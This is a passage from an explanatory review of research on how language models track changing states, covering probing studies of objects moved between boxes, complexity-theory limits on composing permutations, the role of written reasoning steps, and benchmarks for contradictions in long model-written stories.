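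The researchers found the same mixture in nine models of up to 72 billion parameters. When they spread 10,000 tokens of filler through the list, the position signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the items, except the first. A model can therefore bind a fact correctly and still retrieve a neighbouring one.

### Four hypotheses about changing boxes

Tang and colleagues asked what becomes of this machinery when the facts change. Their texts describe seven boxes and up to twelve operations. A shortened example runs roughly as follows:

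> There is an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2. Someone adds a watch to Box 1. Someone removes the jar from Box 2. Then someone moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1.

The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should list the peach, the watch and the apple. Tang and colleagues set out two pairs of competing hypotheses about how it does so:

- **H1:** The model updates the state of every box as it processes the text.
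- **H2:** The model collects the facts about one box when the query names it.
- **H3:** At the query, the model applies the changes to that box in order, in successive layers.
- **H4:** At the query, the model combines the changes in parallel.

To compare H1 with H2, they trained linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the". A global probe was trained to predict which box, if any, held a given object. A local probe was trained to predict only whether the object was in the box named in the query. In the example, the global probe for the clock should output Box 2, and the local one should output "no".

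Most of the 100 possible objects are absent from any one text, so a probe could score well by always predicting that an object is absent. The researchers therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone. For the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). A third set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. The final token therefore carried information about which objects existed and which were in Box 1, but little about where the others were. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern.

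These results favour H2, the view that the model works out a box's contents when asked. The global probes beat chance, but some of their accuracy may come from the objects in the queried box, which the model had just worked out.

To test H3 and H4, Tang and colleagues probed for the box's earlier contents. Box 1 first held the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally all three objects. If the model applied the changes in order, probes for the earlier contents should have worked best in earlier layers. They did not in either model, which supports H4. Small transformers trained on permutations do combine changes across layers, but Tang and colleagues suspect that this is less necessary in the boxes task because each operation names the object again.

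### How the model puts, removes and moves

The model handles a statement that the watch is put into Box 1 much as it handles the opening statement that the peach is there. In both cases, four groups of attention heads retrieve the object. Some of the heads differ, but they pass the position along in the same part of the residual stream.

The model then has to report what it retrieved from both sentences, and Code Llama often failed to. In texts with a single "put", the first object it listed was right 91% of the time, but its complete answer was right only about 19%. It usually listed either the original objects or the new ones. If it had merged the two sets into one record of Box 1, it is not obvious why it would leave one set out.

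Removing the jar requires something else, because the earlier sentence that puts it in Box 2 is still in the text. Tang and colleagues compared the scores the model gave each object as the next word, with and without the removal sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the jar's least, so the jar's score fell relative to the others. This also happened when the query was about a different box, though the relative drop was usually smaller.

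They concluded that the model tags the word "jar" in the removal sentence, and that this tag suppresses the jar for every box. Probes could detect the jar's removal both at "jar" and at the box number that follows, and were more accurate at the number. But erasing the information at the number had no effect, while erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar again, so the model was using the tag on "jar".

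Moving the apple combines the two operations. The model tags the word "apple" as removed and marks the apple as present at the number of its new box. Tang and colleagues have not found the full mechanism of removal, so it is unclear how the apple then avoids suppression in Box 1. Presumably the mark for presence outweighs the tag for removal.

The original task cannot expose a global tag, since no two boxes ever hold the same kind of object.

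### The errors that a global tag predicts

Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the tag should cause a mistake. In each situation, the correct answer includes an object that the model may leave out because the text mentions its removal. For the texts where this happened, they then erased the tag in a single layer. The table gives the results for the best layer.

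| Situation | Object missing, Code Llama 13B | Object missing, Llama 3.1 70B | Restored by erasing the tag, 13B | Restored by erasing the tag, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Someone takes the peach out of Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

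The two-pill example provides the best evidence. In the hat example, a sensible reader might suspect that the writer had confused the box numbers and conclude that the hat is gone. A sensible reader would have no similar reason to lose track of the second pill, and erasing the tag usually brought the pill back.

Erasing the tag helped Code Llama much less with the peach. Here a model also has to register that the peach went into Box 0 after someone removed it, and erasing the tag doesn't help with the order of events. The larger Llama almost never made this mistake, so its 50% repair rate comes from only a few texts. A global tag explains the smaller model's errors better than the larger one's.

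Training on code does not seem to cause the tag's effect on unrelated boxes. The effect also appeared in Mistral 7B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Tang and colleagues list as models without such training.

### What the probes could have missed

The global probes looked for the contents of seven boxes at a single token, and a model may not gather that much in one place even when nothing changes. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. At the end of each sentence, their probes recovered the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. Earlier characters' traits were harder to recover, except for the first character's.

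The global score may therefore be low because a token carries little information about earlier entities, rather than because the model fails to update them. Running the global probes on texts without operations would help separate these explanations.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the model used its copy of the previous character's trait only for some questions. Suppose Alice is tall and the text then describes Bob. Changing the activations at Bob's description affected the model's answer when it was asked who came after Alice, but not when it was asked whether anyone was tall. To answer the second question, the model used Alice's own description.

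Tang and colleagues also probed the box numbers in the operation phrases, where a model could store each box's latest contents. In Code Llama, these probes found only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and 13% of the objects they predicted were in the box were there. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 51% and 15%. Code Llama's local probes at the final "the" did better, with 63% and 57%.

This check has a serious weakness, because the researchers probed only the last layer at those phrases. They chose it because the probes at the final token had worked best near the top of the network. But later tokens cannot attend to the last layer's output, so any record they could use would have to be in a lower layer. In the stories about Bob and Carla, the useful information at the drink tokens was around layers 33 to 38 of 80.

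Another of their tests partly fills this gap. They used the same kind of probe that had found the removal tag in Code Llama's early layers to look for the current status of every box-object pair mentioned so far. The probes performed close to chance, so the tags did not accumulate from one operation to the next. But this test again required each token to carry the state of many boxes, so it does not show whether the middle layers hold an updated record of a single box.

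All these probes were linear, and a linear probe can miss a state that the network represents in an unexpected form. With Othello-GPT, for example, researchers could read the board with a linear probe only after they changed the labels.

The probe results may also depend on the prompt. Tang and colleagues ran the probes without worked examples. Without them, Llama 3.1 correctly listed the contents of 28.8% of the boxes that had changed once, compared with 91.3% when the prompt included two examples. Some of the shortfall arose because models often failed to report empty boxes as empty. But Tang and colleagues also saw signs that examples can change how a model handles removals, so probes might give different results with the two-example prompt, where the model does well.

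Newer models may also bind facts differently. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push a model to link two people to one word. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance when it had to say who did what with the food and the drinks, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well. Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of these two models, so outside researchers cannot trace how the models do it. Both companies have since released stronger models.

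Oh and Demberg reached a similar conclusion to Tang and colleagues by changing activations instead of using probes. In their texts about swapped boxes, the model carries information about the swap forward through intermediate tokens and applies it when it retrieves the answer, rather than storing a new set of pairings at the swap. The two studies make it unlikely that these models keep a complete, current inventory of the boxes. The evidence against smaller updates, stored separately for each box, is weaker.

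### When the question comes first

Tang and colleagues always named the box at the end, so nothing singled out one box while the models were processing the operations. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* that when a question is asked can change how a model works out the answer. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of objects and asked, for example, which one was a fruit.

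When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads searched the list from the final token. A head's query is the part of its computation that determines what it attends to. When researchers copied these heads' queries from a prompt about fruit into a prompt about vehicles, the model picked the fruit from the second prompt's list in 86% of cases. Disabling these heads, fewer than 2% of the total, reduced accuracy to 22.5% on questions the model had answered correctly.

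When the question came before the list, copying the query had almost no effect. The model now checked each object as it reached it and stored the result in that object's activations. The researchers confirmed this when they copied the stored "match" into a different object's activations and the model chose that object. The searching heads remained partly active, so the model seems to have both procedures and to rely more on one or the other.

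This shows that a model can prepare an answer early if it already has the question. The objects in these lists never move, so we can't tell whether a model would also keep updating its record of a box named in advance. Human readers, too, infer different things depending on why they are reading. Stories often raise a question long before they answer it, so a fair test would include some texts that do.

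### Does reconstruction count as having a situation model?

Oh and Demberg use "situation model" for a picture that the model keeps and updates, so reconstructing the state when asked does not count. Before the query, the probes found no representation of Box 1 that combined the peach, the watch and the apple. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a network as containing a state only once a simple function can read it. The missing pill is another reason to say that the model lacks a situation model, because a reader who pictured two boxes, each with a pill, would not conclude that both were empty after someone opened one.

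However, van Dijk and Kintsch defined a situation model by what it represents, not by when a reader builds it. People also don't work out many details until they need them, such as whether the seaweed is near the castle. A language model can need such details without being asked an explicit question. For example, it needs the contents of the box to continue a story after "Ana opened the box and found".

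The second answer is more convincing, but it applies only to the part of the scene that the model reconstructs. As they process the text, these models store something like a textbase, a set of stated facts with tags for finding them. When asked a question, they combine some of those facts into a small piece of a situation model, such as the contents of one box. These pieces amount to a model of the whole scene only if they agree with one another, regardless of which question comes first. Code Llama and Llama 3.1 did not reliably meet that condition, since removing the pill from Box 0 could also make it disappear from Box 3.

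## How many changes can a model follow without writing anything down?

In the boxes task, each instruction names the object it moves, so a model can collect the instructions that matter and combine them without following their order step by step. That doesn't work when a text mentions only who trades places with whom. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve start in rooms 1 to 5 and then swap rooms in pairs:

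| Event | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cleo swap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cleo and Dan swap | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Dan and Eve swap | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Eve ends up in room 1. To work this out, a reader has to know where Dan was just before the last swap, which depends on where Cleo was before that, and so on back to the first line. If the same four swaps happened in reverse order, Eve would end up in room 4 and Ana in room 5.

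A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of things, and composing permutations means carrying them out one after another. The five people can occupy the rooms in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The 120 permutations of five things form a group under composition, called S₅. If a text describes the permutations a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in that order, the product a₁a₂…aₙ gives the final arrangement. Computing this product for sequences of any length is the word problem for S₅. Storing the answer takes only seven bits, so the hard part is computing it.

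### Combining swaps in a tree

A transformer that applied one swap per layer would run out of layers after a few dozen swaps. It can do better because composition is associative, which means that a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). The order has to stay the same, but the grouping can change. The model can therefore combine neighbouring swaps before it knows where anyone is:

```
swap 1    swap 2    swap 3    swap 4
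     \    /              \    /
   swaps 1-2           swaps 3-4
            \         /
             swaps 1-4
```

After the first two swaps, Ana has Ben's room, Ben has Cleo's and Cleo has Ana's. The last two swaps move Cleo to Dan's room, Dan to Eve's and Eve to Cleo's. A layer can compute both results at the same time, and the next layer combines them. Eve gets the room that Cleo had after the first two swaps, which was originally Ana's, so Eve is in room 1.

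This procedure, called an associative scan, needs two levels for four swaps, three for eight and ten for 1,024. Since n swaps need about log₂ n levels, doubling the number of swaps adds only one level.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The number of levels still grows with the list, while a model's number of layers is fixed. There might be a cleverer method that needs the same number of layers for every list. Complexity theorists address this question by comparing two classes of problems:

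- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the input, but only polynomially.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate takes at most two inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

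In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that log-precision transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Log precision means that, for an input of n tokens, the model stores each number in at most c log n bits, where c is a constant. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the S₅ word problem is NC¹-complete, so if it were in TC⁰, every problem in NC¹ would be too, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, and if so, no such transformer can solve the S₅ word problem at every length.

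The limit first appears with five people. With three, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can track whether the number of swaps is odd or even and count three-way rotations modulo 3.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, extended the result to another kind of language model. A state-space model carries a vector h from one token to the next:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

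where xᵢ is the current input. This looks like incremental tracking, since each new state depends on the last. But in S4 the matrix A is the same for every token, and in Mamba it is diagonal. In both cases, a fixed-depth circuit can compute all the steps in parallel, so these models are also limited to TC⁰. In experiments, Merrill and colleagues found that neither they nor transformers learned to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network did so with one. Letting the input determine the whole matrix A removed the limit.

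### Is the conjecture still open?

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Merrill and colleagues note that no problem solvable in polynomial time is known to lie outside TC⁰. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still described proving strong lower bounds against TC⁰ as a central open problem.

AI systems have since settled several famous questions in complexity theory. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November. Those proofs concern circuits that add and multiply numbers and do not separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Also in November, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, still treated the separation as an assumption.

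Widely used assumptions can turn out to be false. Many results relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October, as the blog Computational Complexity explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If TC⁰ and NC¹ proved to be equal, the argument against transformers would fail. But transformers still might not be able to track the five people, because they may not be able to do everything that a TC⁰ circuit can.

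### Why the theorem does not limit short stories

The theorem rules out a single model that works at every length, but it allows a model that works for four swaps, or for 1,000. An associative scan of 1,000 swaps has only ten levels, and large models have several dozen layers, although each level may take more than one layer.

Most stories are also easier than the room swaps. Petty and colleagues arrange state tracking into four levels, using changes to a program's variables as examples:

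| Level | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x = 4, never changed | find the value |
| New values | x = 4, later x = 2 | find the latest value |
| Self-reference | x = x + 5 | combine each change with the old value |
| Reference | x and y swap values | follow values between variables |

A sentence such as "Ana put the key in her pocket" belongs to the second level, because it gives the key's new location and makes the earlier ones irrelevant. After a swap, the earlier events still matter, so a mistake about any of them can change the answer. The argument from TC⁰ and NC¹ applies only to the fourth level. Other theoretical results, which assume that a transformer computes with less precision, show that it cannot solve some problems on the second level either.

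Failures on short lists therefore need another explanation. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 sequences of permutations of five items and asked for the result without letting it write any steps. It got 3 of 100 two-event sequences right, and its usual error was to give the latest permutation as the answer. Two events need only one composition, so a shortage of layers is very unlikely to have caused the failures. The model had evidently not learned to do this composition in one pass.

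### Two mechanisms in trained transformers

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines how transformers trained on the task solve it. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and trained models, mostly a 160-million-parameter Pythia, to give the arrangement after every permutation. Some of the models showed signs of an associative scan. Others first worked out whether the answer was an odd or even permutation, then used something like a scan to find the rest.

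A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. Write ε = 0 for even and ε = 1 for odd. The parity of the arrangement after t permutations is

ε(a₁a₂…aₜ) = ε(a₁) + ε(a₂) + … + ε(aₜ), modulo 2.

Order doesn't matter in a sum, so a transformer can compute parity in a fixed number of layers. In the rooms example, four swaps make an even permutation. That rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements, but the model still has to identify the right one among the other 60.

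The researchers used activation patching to tell the mechanisms apart. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some later one, and checked whether the original answer came back. In a step-by-step mechanism, information about the first permutation would move one position per layer. In a scan, its reach would double with each layer, so the researchers would have to restore exponentially longer stretches in deeper layers, which is what they found. In the models that used parity, restoring the middle layers often recovered everything about the answer except its parity, which the models had already passed to the end of the sequence.

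Several other results supported this distinction:

- **Probes.** The share of arrangements that a linear probe could read rose roughly exponentially with depth in both kinds of model. In those that used parity, a probe could read parity several layers earlier.
- **Attention.** Models that used parity had early attention heads that attended to odd permutations. The others had no such heads, and the attention in their later layers formed a sparse, tree-like pattern.
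- **Training.** Models that used parity learned it for the whole sequence first and the exact arrangement later. The others improved at both together.
- **Longer sequences.** Both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly. In models that used parity, the parity of the answer stayed correct for longer than the answer itself. Models that relied on a scan alone generally coped better with longer sequences.

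The order of the training examples alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. Training a model first to predict parity made it more likely to learn the parity shortcut. Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that processed the events one at a time or computed the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. They caution that each mechanism must produce its associated patterns, but those patterns do not prove that a model uses exactly that algorithm.

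These models do represent the current arrangement at each position, before any question is asked. Probes of Code Llama and Llama 3.1 found no such representation in the boxes task. But these models were trained to report the arrangement after every event, which ordinary text doesn't require. Their lower layers also represent combined changes, such as "Eve gets Cleo's room", over longer and longer stretches of the list, rather than where everyone is. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use either mechanism for situations described in ordinary language.

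### Writing the steps down

Models can avoid the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. If a model writes "After swap 2: Ana 2, Ben 3, Cleo 1, Dan 4, Eve 5", that line becomes part of the transcript, and the model can process it with all its layers when it works out the next line. Each line requires only the latest arrangement and the next swap, however long the list is. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer can solve the S₅ word problem at any length if it can write a number of steps proportional to the number of events.

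When Lee let the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 write out its steps, it got 96 of 100 two-event sequences right instead of 3. It also solved every sequence of 8, 16 and 32 events, using about 230 to 250 tokens per event. At 64 events, it got 24 of 25 final answers right. At 256 events, it got every step right in only one of four sequences.

Writing down each step removes the limit on depth, but the steps still have to be accurate. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors never cancel out, it will complete 1,000 steps correctly only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To complete all 1,000 correctly 95% of the time, it could make only about one error in 20,000 steps.

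### Code that prints its state

Writing down the state can also help a model during training. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutations into Python sessions in which commands rearrange variables and occasional print statements reveal some of their values. The model had to learn to track the variables by predicting the next token, as in ordinary training.

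They first trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 on sessions with 64 commands. When each command only swapped two variables, the model's accuracy fell rapidly as the print statements went from one after every command to one after every four. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task.

Siems and colleagues then compared a transformer with DeltaNet, a recurrent model, both with 280 million parameters. DeltaNet keeps a matrix H and multiplies it at each token by

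I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number, both of which depend on the token. If β = 2 and k = (1, −1, 0, …, 0)/√2, this multiplication exchanges the first two rows of H, so the model can carry out a swap directly on its stored state. The usual version restricts β to between 0 and 1, which rules this out. A version that allowed values up to 2 learned to track the variables and remained accurate on longer sessions in all five training runs. The usual version and the transformer did not learn the task reliably.

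In the successful model, a single head in layer 12 consistently set β to about 2. Reducing β in that head damaged the model's accuracy, but reducing it in any other head in the layer made no difference. This is much closer to incremental tracking than anything Tang and colleagues found in the boxes task.

Real programs add another difficulty, because the text may not show what happened. If a program swaps a and b only when a random number is below 0.5, a reader can't tell from the code which order they are in. The best a model can do is give each order a probability of one half, then become certain when the program prints a. Siems and colleagues show that linear recurrent models such as DeltaNet can struggle with this. Stories have similar gaps, for example when someone may have moved the key while Ana was asleep.

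### A thousand room swaps

Lee's hardest reasoning test used documents similar to the example with Ana and Eve. Each listed five people and their rooms, followed by 100, 300 or 1,000 numbered lines of the form "X and Y swapped rooms". The models then had to give everyone's room. There were five documents of each length, all in Korean. The prompt included an instruction not to run code or use tools, and an answer counted only if all five rooms were right.

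Of the ten models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps by reasoning alone. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 each solved four, and Grok 4.7 solved one. The other four solved none, even though everyone in one document ended up where they had started, so answering that nobody had moved would have been correct. Among them, Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every document before answering.

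The successful models used many reasoning tokens. Sonnet's median rose from 3,092 for 100 swaps to 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap at every length. GPT-6.1 Sol used 15,534 for 1,000 swaps. One would expect Sonnet's pattern of growth if the models were working through the list in writing.

Lee also split the work between the model and a simple program. The model extracted the pair of names from each line, and the program applied the swaps in order. With this split, all seven models tested both ways at this length solved all five documents, including the four models that had solved none by reasoning. They could evidently read the individual events, so their failures must have come from combining 1,000 of them, or in Nemotron's case from running out of room to do so. Lee acknowledges that other researchers had already divided work this way. The method suits these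 documents well because their format is so rigid that a short text-matching rule could extract the names just as accurately. On questions about free conversation, GPT-6.1 Terra did worse with the split than without it.

Five documents per length is a small sample, but a larger benchmark also shows that the task is hard. Petty and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on their four levels of state tracking. The models did well on the first two levels, but on the other two they fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

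Some of these failures may have occurred because the models ran out of output tokens. When Lee ran part of the benchmark with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 long problems on the third level and ran out of tokens on the other 13. The limit does not explain the results for GPT-6 Sol, which finished 28 of the same 30 problems but got only one right. With four times the limit and a higher reasoning setting, it solved four.

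### State in activations and state in text

When a model holds an arrangement only in its activations, the arrangement is available only from some layer upwards, and that layer is higher for longer lists. Writing the arrangement down makes it available from the first layer, because the transcript then states what the document only implies, and the model can look it up like any other stated fact.

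A written state is also exact. To write "Eve 1", the model has to choose one room, and the next step starts from that choice rather than from a vector that may point only roughly towards room 1. If the choice is wrong, the steps that follow start from the wrong state. In one of Lee's runs, a single misread permutation at event 278 made the program's record wrong from that point on, at 43,410 positions in all. Errors are easier to recover from in stories, where a line such as "Ana was back in room 1" corrects any earlier mistake about where she was.

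Text preserves only what the model writes, and only while it stays in the transcript. Private reasoning may be removed after the model has answered. A model writing a story normally doesn't list who is where, so the story's sentences serve as the record, much like the print statements in the Python sessions. If the model writes in one chapter that Ana has moved to the garden, it can rely on that sentence in the next. But it has to work out her location again each time it matters if the move is only implied by a series of earlier events.

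## Do models notice and avoid contradictions in long stories?

A model that uses its own earlier sentences as a record can still contradict them, because it doesn't find the relevant sentence or doesn't work out what that sentence implies. Researchers test for this either by giving a model a finished story and checking whether it notices a contradiction, or by asking it to write a story and counting the contradictions. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. When asked to check a passage, it might notice that Ruth's cup can't have been in two places at once, but still make a similar mistake when writing its own story.

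### Mary's order, with models as readers

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, gave language models the kind of story that Albrecht and O'Brien had used to slow readers down. They took 18 pairs of stories from a later reading study and wrote seven more pairs with help from Claude. The stories in each pair differ only in a passage before the critical sentence, so Mary's cheeseburger fits one version and conflicts with the other.

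The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first measured the perplexity of the critical sentence, which is higher when a model assigns the words lower probability. On average, every model gave the sentence a higher perplexity in the inconsistent version. This test is the closest equivalent of the reading-time experiment, because nobody had told the readers or the models to look for mistakes. By this measure, the models responded to Mary's order much as people did.

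Linear probes could also distinguish the versions. Their accuracy was 80% to 96%, depending on the model, at the last token of the critical sentence, but only 60% to 82% at the last token of the story. The drop is weak evidence of forgetting, because the information may have stayed at the word "cheeseburger", where later tokens could still attend to it.

De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected surprise rather than contradiction. If Mary had ordered every dish on the menu, the sentence would have been improbable but wouldn't have conflicted with her diet. Researchers would need stories with unexpected but consistent events to tell the two apart.

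When asked directly, the models did worse. They rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave the consistent stories an average of 6.5 and the inconsistent ones 4.6, the widest gap of any model. Qwen2.5 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61, although a probe of its activations at the critical sentence was 80% accurate. Asking a true-or-false question about the story's coherence instead did not help.

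Two of the models reasoned in writing before they answered, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that this did not solve the problem. Qwen3 8B, one of the two, flagged a possible inconsistency in a character called Bill exercising before and after his walks. But it also rated consistent stories 6.2 and inconsistent ones 5.0, a wider gap than the much larger Qwen2.5 72B produced. This result does not show that reasoning is useless, though reasoning may not explain the wider gap, because Qwen3 is also a newer model.

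The study also compares models with people only on reading times, not on ratings. Some readers might still call the story fairly coherent when a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger, since breaking her diet is odd but possible.

### Settings and characters

In 15 of the 25 pairs, someone acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event conflicts with the setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans for a formal restaurant. For settings, the probes were generally more accurate and the difference in perplexity was larger. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely on general knowledge about places such as formal restaurants, whereas they can learn about Mary's diet only from her story. If so, the models would be better at applying a schema than at tracking a particular person.

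The perplexity results support this less than they seem to. On the original 18 pairs, an inconsistency raised Llama 3.1 70B's average perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings and from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits. The absolute increase was larger for settings, but perplexity nearly doubled in both cases. The proportional increase was larger for settings in four of the six models and for traits in the other two.

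It is also unclear whether people differ from models here. Readers spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the critical sentences about settings and 1,914 on those about traits, which is not a significant difference. But the researchers had too little data to test whether one kind of inconsistency slowed readers more than the other.

### Finding a plot hole

Mary's stories are short, and contradictions in ordinary fiction can be harder to find. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) created plot holes in old fairy tales and other short stories. They had a model rewrite each story with one early fact reversed, then joined the original first act to the rest of the rewritten version. People checked that each result contained a real contradiction. The models being tested had to say whether a story had a plot hole and which sentences caused it.

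On stories averaging 731 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76% of the time about whether a story contained a contradiction, the same as a group of nine English students. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, its accuracy fell to 56%. The best model on these longer stories, OpenAI's o1, reached 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Both models came out in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

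The kinds of mistakes may be more informative. People tended to overlook details, while models often reported plot holes that did not exist. For example, models treated a character's bluff as a contradiction or miscounted the surviving characters. A model that miscounts the survivors has a wrong picture of the scene, whereas a person who misses a detail may just have an incomplete one.

### Counting contradictions in new stories

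For generation, the main test is ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, published in March 2026. It contains 2,000 prompts, most of which ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. The benchmark divides errors into 19 types in five categories:

- **Timeline and plot**, such as conflicting dates or an event without a cause.
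- **Characters**, such as someone forgetting a friend or losing an ability.
- **World**, such as a broken rule of magic or a city that changes place.
- **Factual details**, such as eye colour, names and numbers.
- **Narration**, such as an unexplained switch from "I" to "she".

In one of the stories, the label on a box dates a donation of books to 1983. Caroline later recalls that her grandmother gave the books away when Caroline was in middle school, which was in the late 1970s. Each sentence is fine on its own, and a reader has to work out Caroline's age to notice the contradiction.

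An automated checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini searches each story for such conflicts and quotes both passages as evidence. For a story with e errors and w words, the error density is

e / (w / 10,000).

A model's score is the average over its stories. The table shows part of the range.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
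| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| LongAlign 13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. Most models made more errors when they had only a premise than when the prompt supplied more of the story. Mistakes about factual details and time were the most common.

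### When and where models contradict themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues also measured two Qwen3 models' uncertainty using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In passages with errors, average entropy was 19% higher than in the text as a whole for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12% higher for the 30-billion-parameter one. The researchers' conclusion that the models did not make the mistakes unknowingly goes too far, because entropy may be higher for any name, date or number, right or wrong. A fairer test would compare entropy for false details and correct details of the same kind.

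The distance between a fact and its contradiction may indicate whether a model lost the fact over a long stretch of text. On average, contradictions about geography came 31% of the story's length after the original fact, and those about dates came 30% after it, or roughly 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. Unexplained changes of viewpoint came after only 5%, so they are probably local errors.

Most contradictions appeared around the middle of the story. For six of the seven error types with published figures, the contradiction came between 34% and 49% of the way through. This is a little surprising, because later passages have more earlier facts to contradict. If someone picked two points in a story at random, the later one would on average be two-thirds of the way through. The models may write more carefully towards the end, or the checker may miss more errors there. However, models don't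 generally neglect endings. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Flows* that models summarising novels emphasised the endings more than people did.

### How many errors does the checker miss?

Li, Guo and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories in which a model had planted 1,000 errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its 622 reports matched a planted error. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found only 14% or 17% of the errors (the paper gives both figures). If the checker did equally well on ordinary stories, the true number of errors would be about 1.6 times the reported number (0.884 / 0.55).

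But these stories had five planted errors each, far more than ordinary stories contain. The checker also made 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. That is four times the total number of errors it reported per GPT-5 story, so it must raise fewer false alarms on GPT-5's stories. The validation can't show how many of the reports about GPT-5's stories are genuine.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes a human check of 36 stories written for ConStory-Bench prompts. The automatic judge reported eight types of error across the stories. Human readers confirmed four of them and found one the judge had missed. Given how few planted errors the novelists found, these readers may have missed some too.

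Changing the checker can change the scores much more than this. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the checker and revised its instructions. They also noticed that the benchmark's released code counts types of error, so two contradictions of the same type in one story count once. By this count, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 6.2 errors per 10,000 words in stories of about 10,000 words written in a single pass. Counting every contradiction gave 9.3. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 5.4 and 8.0.

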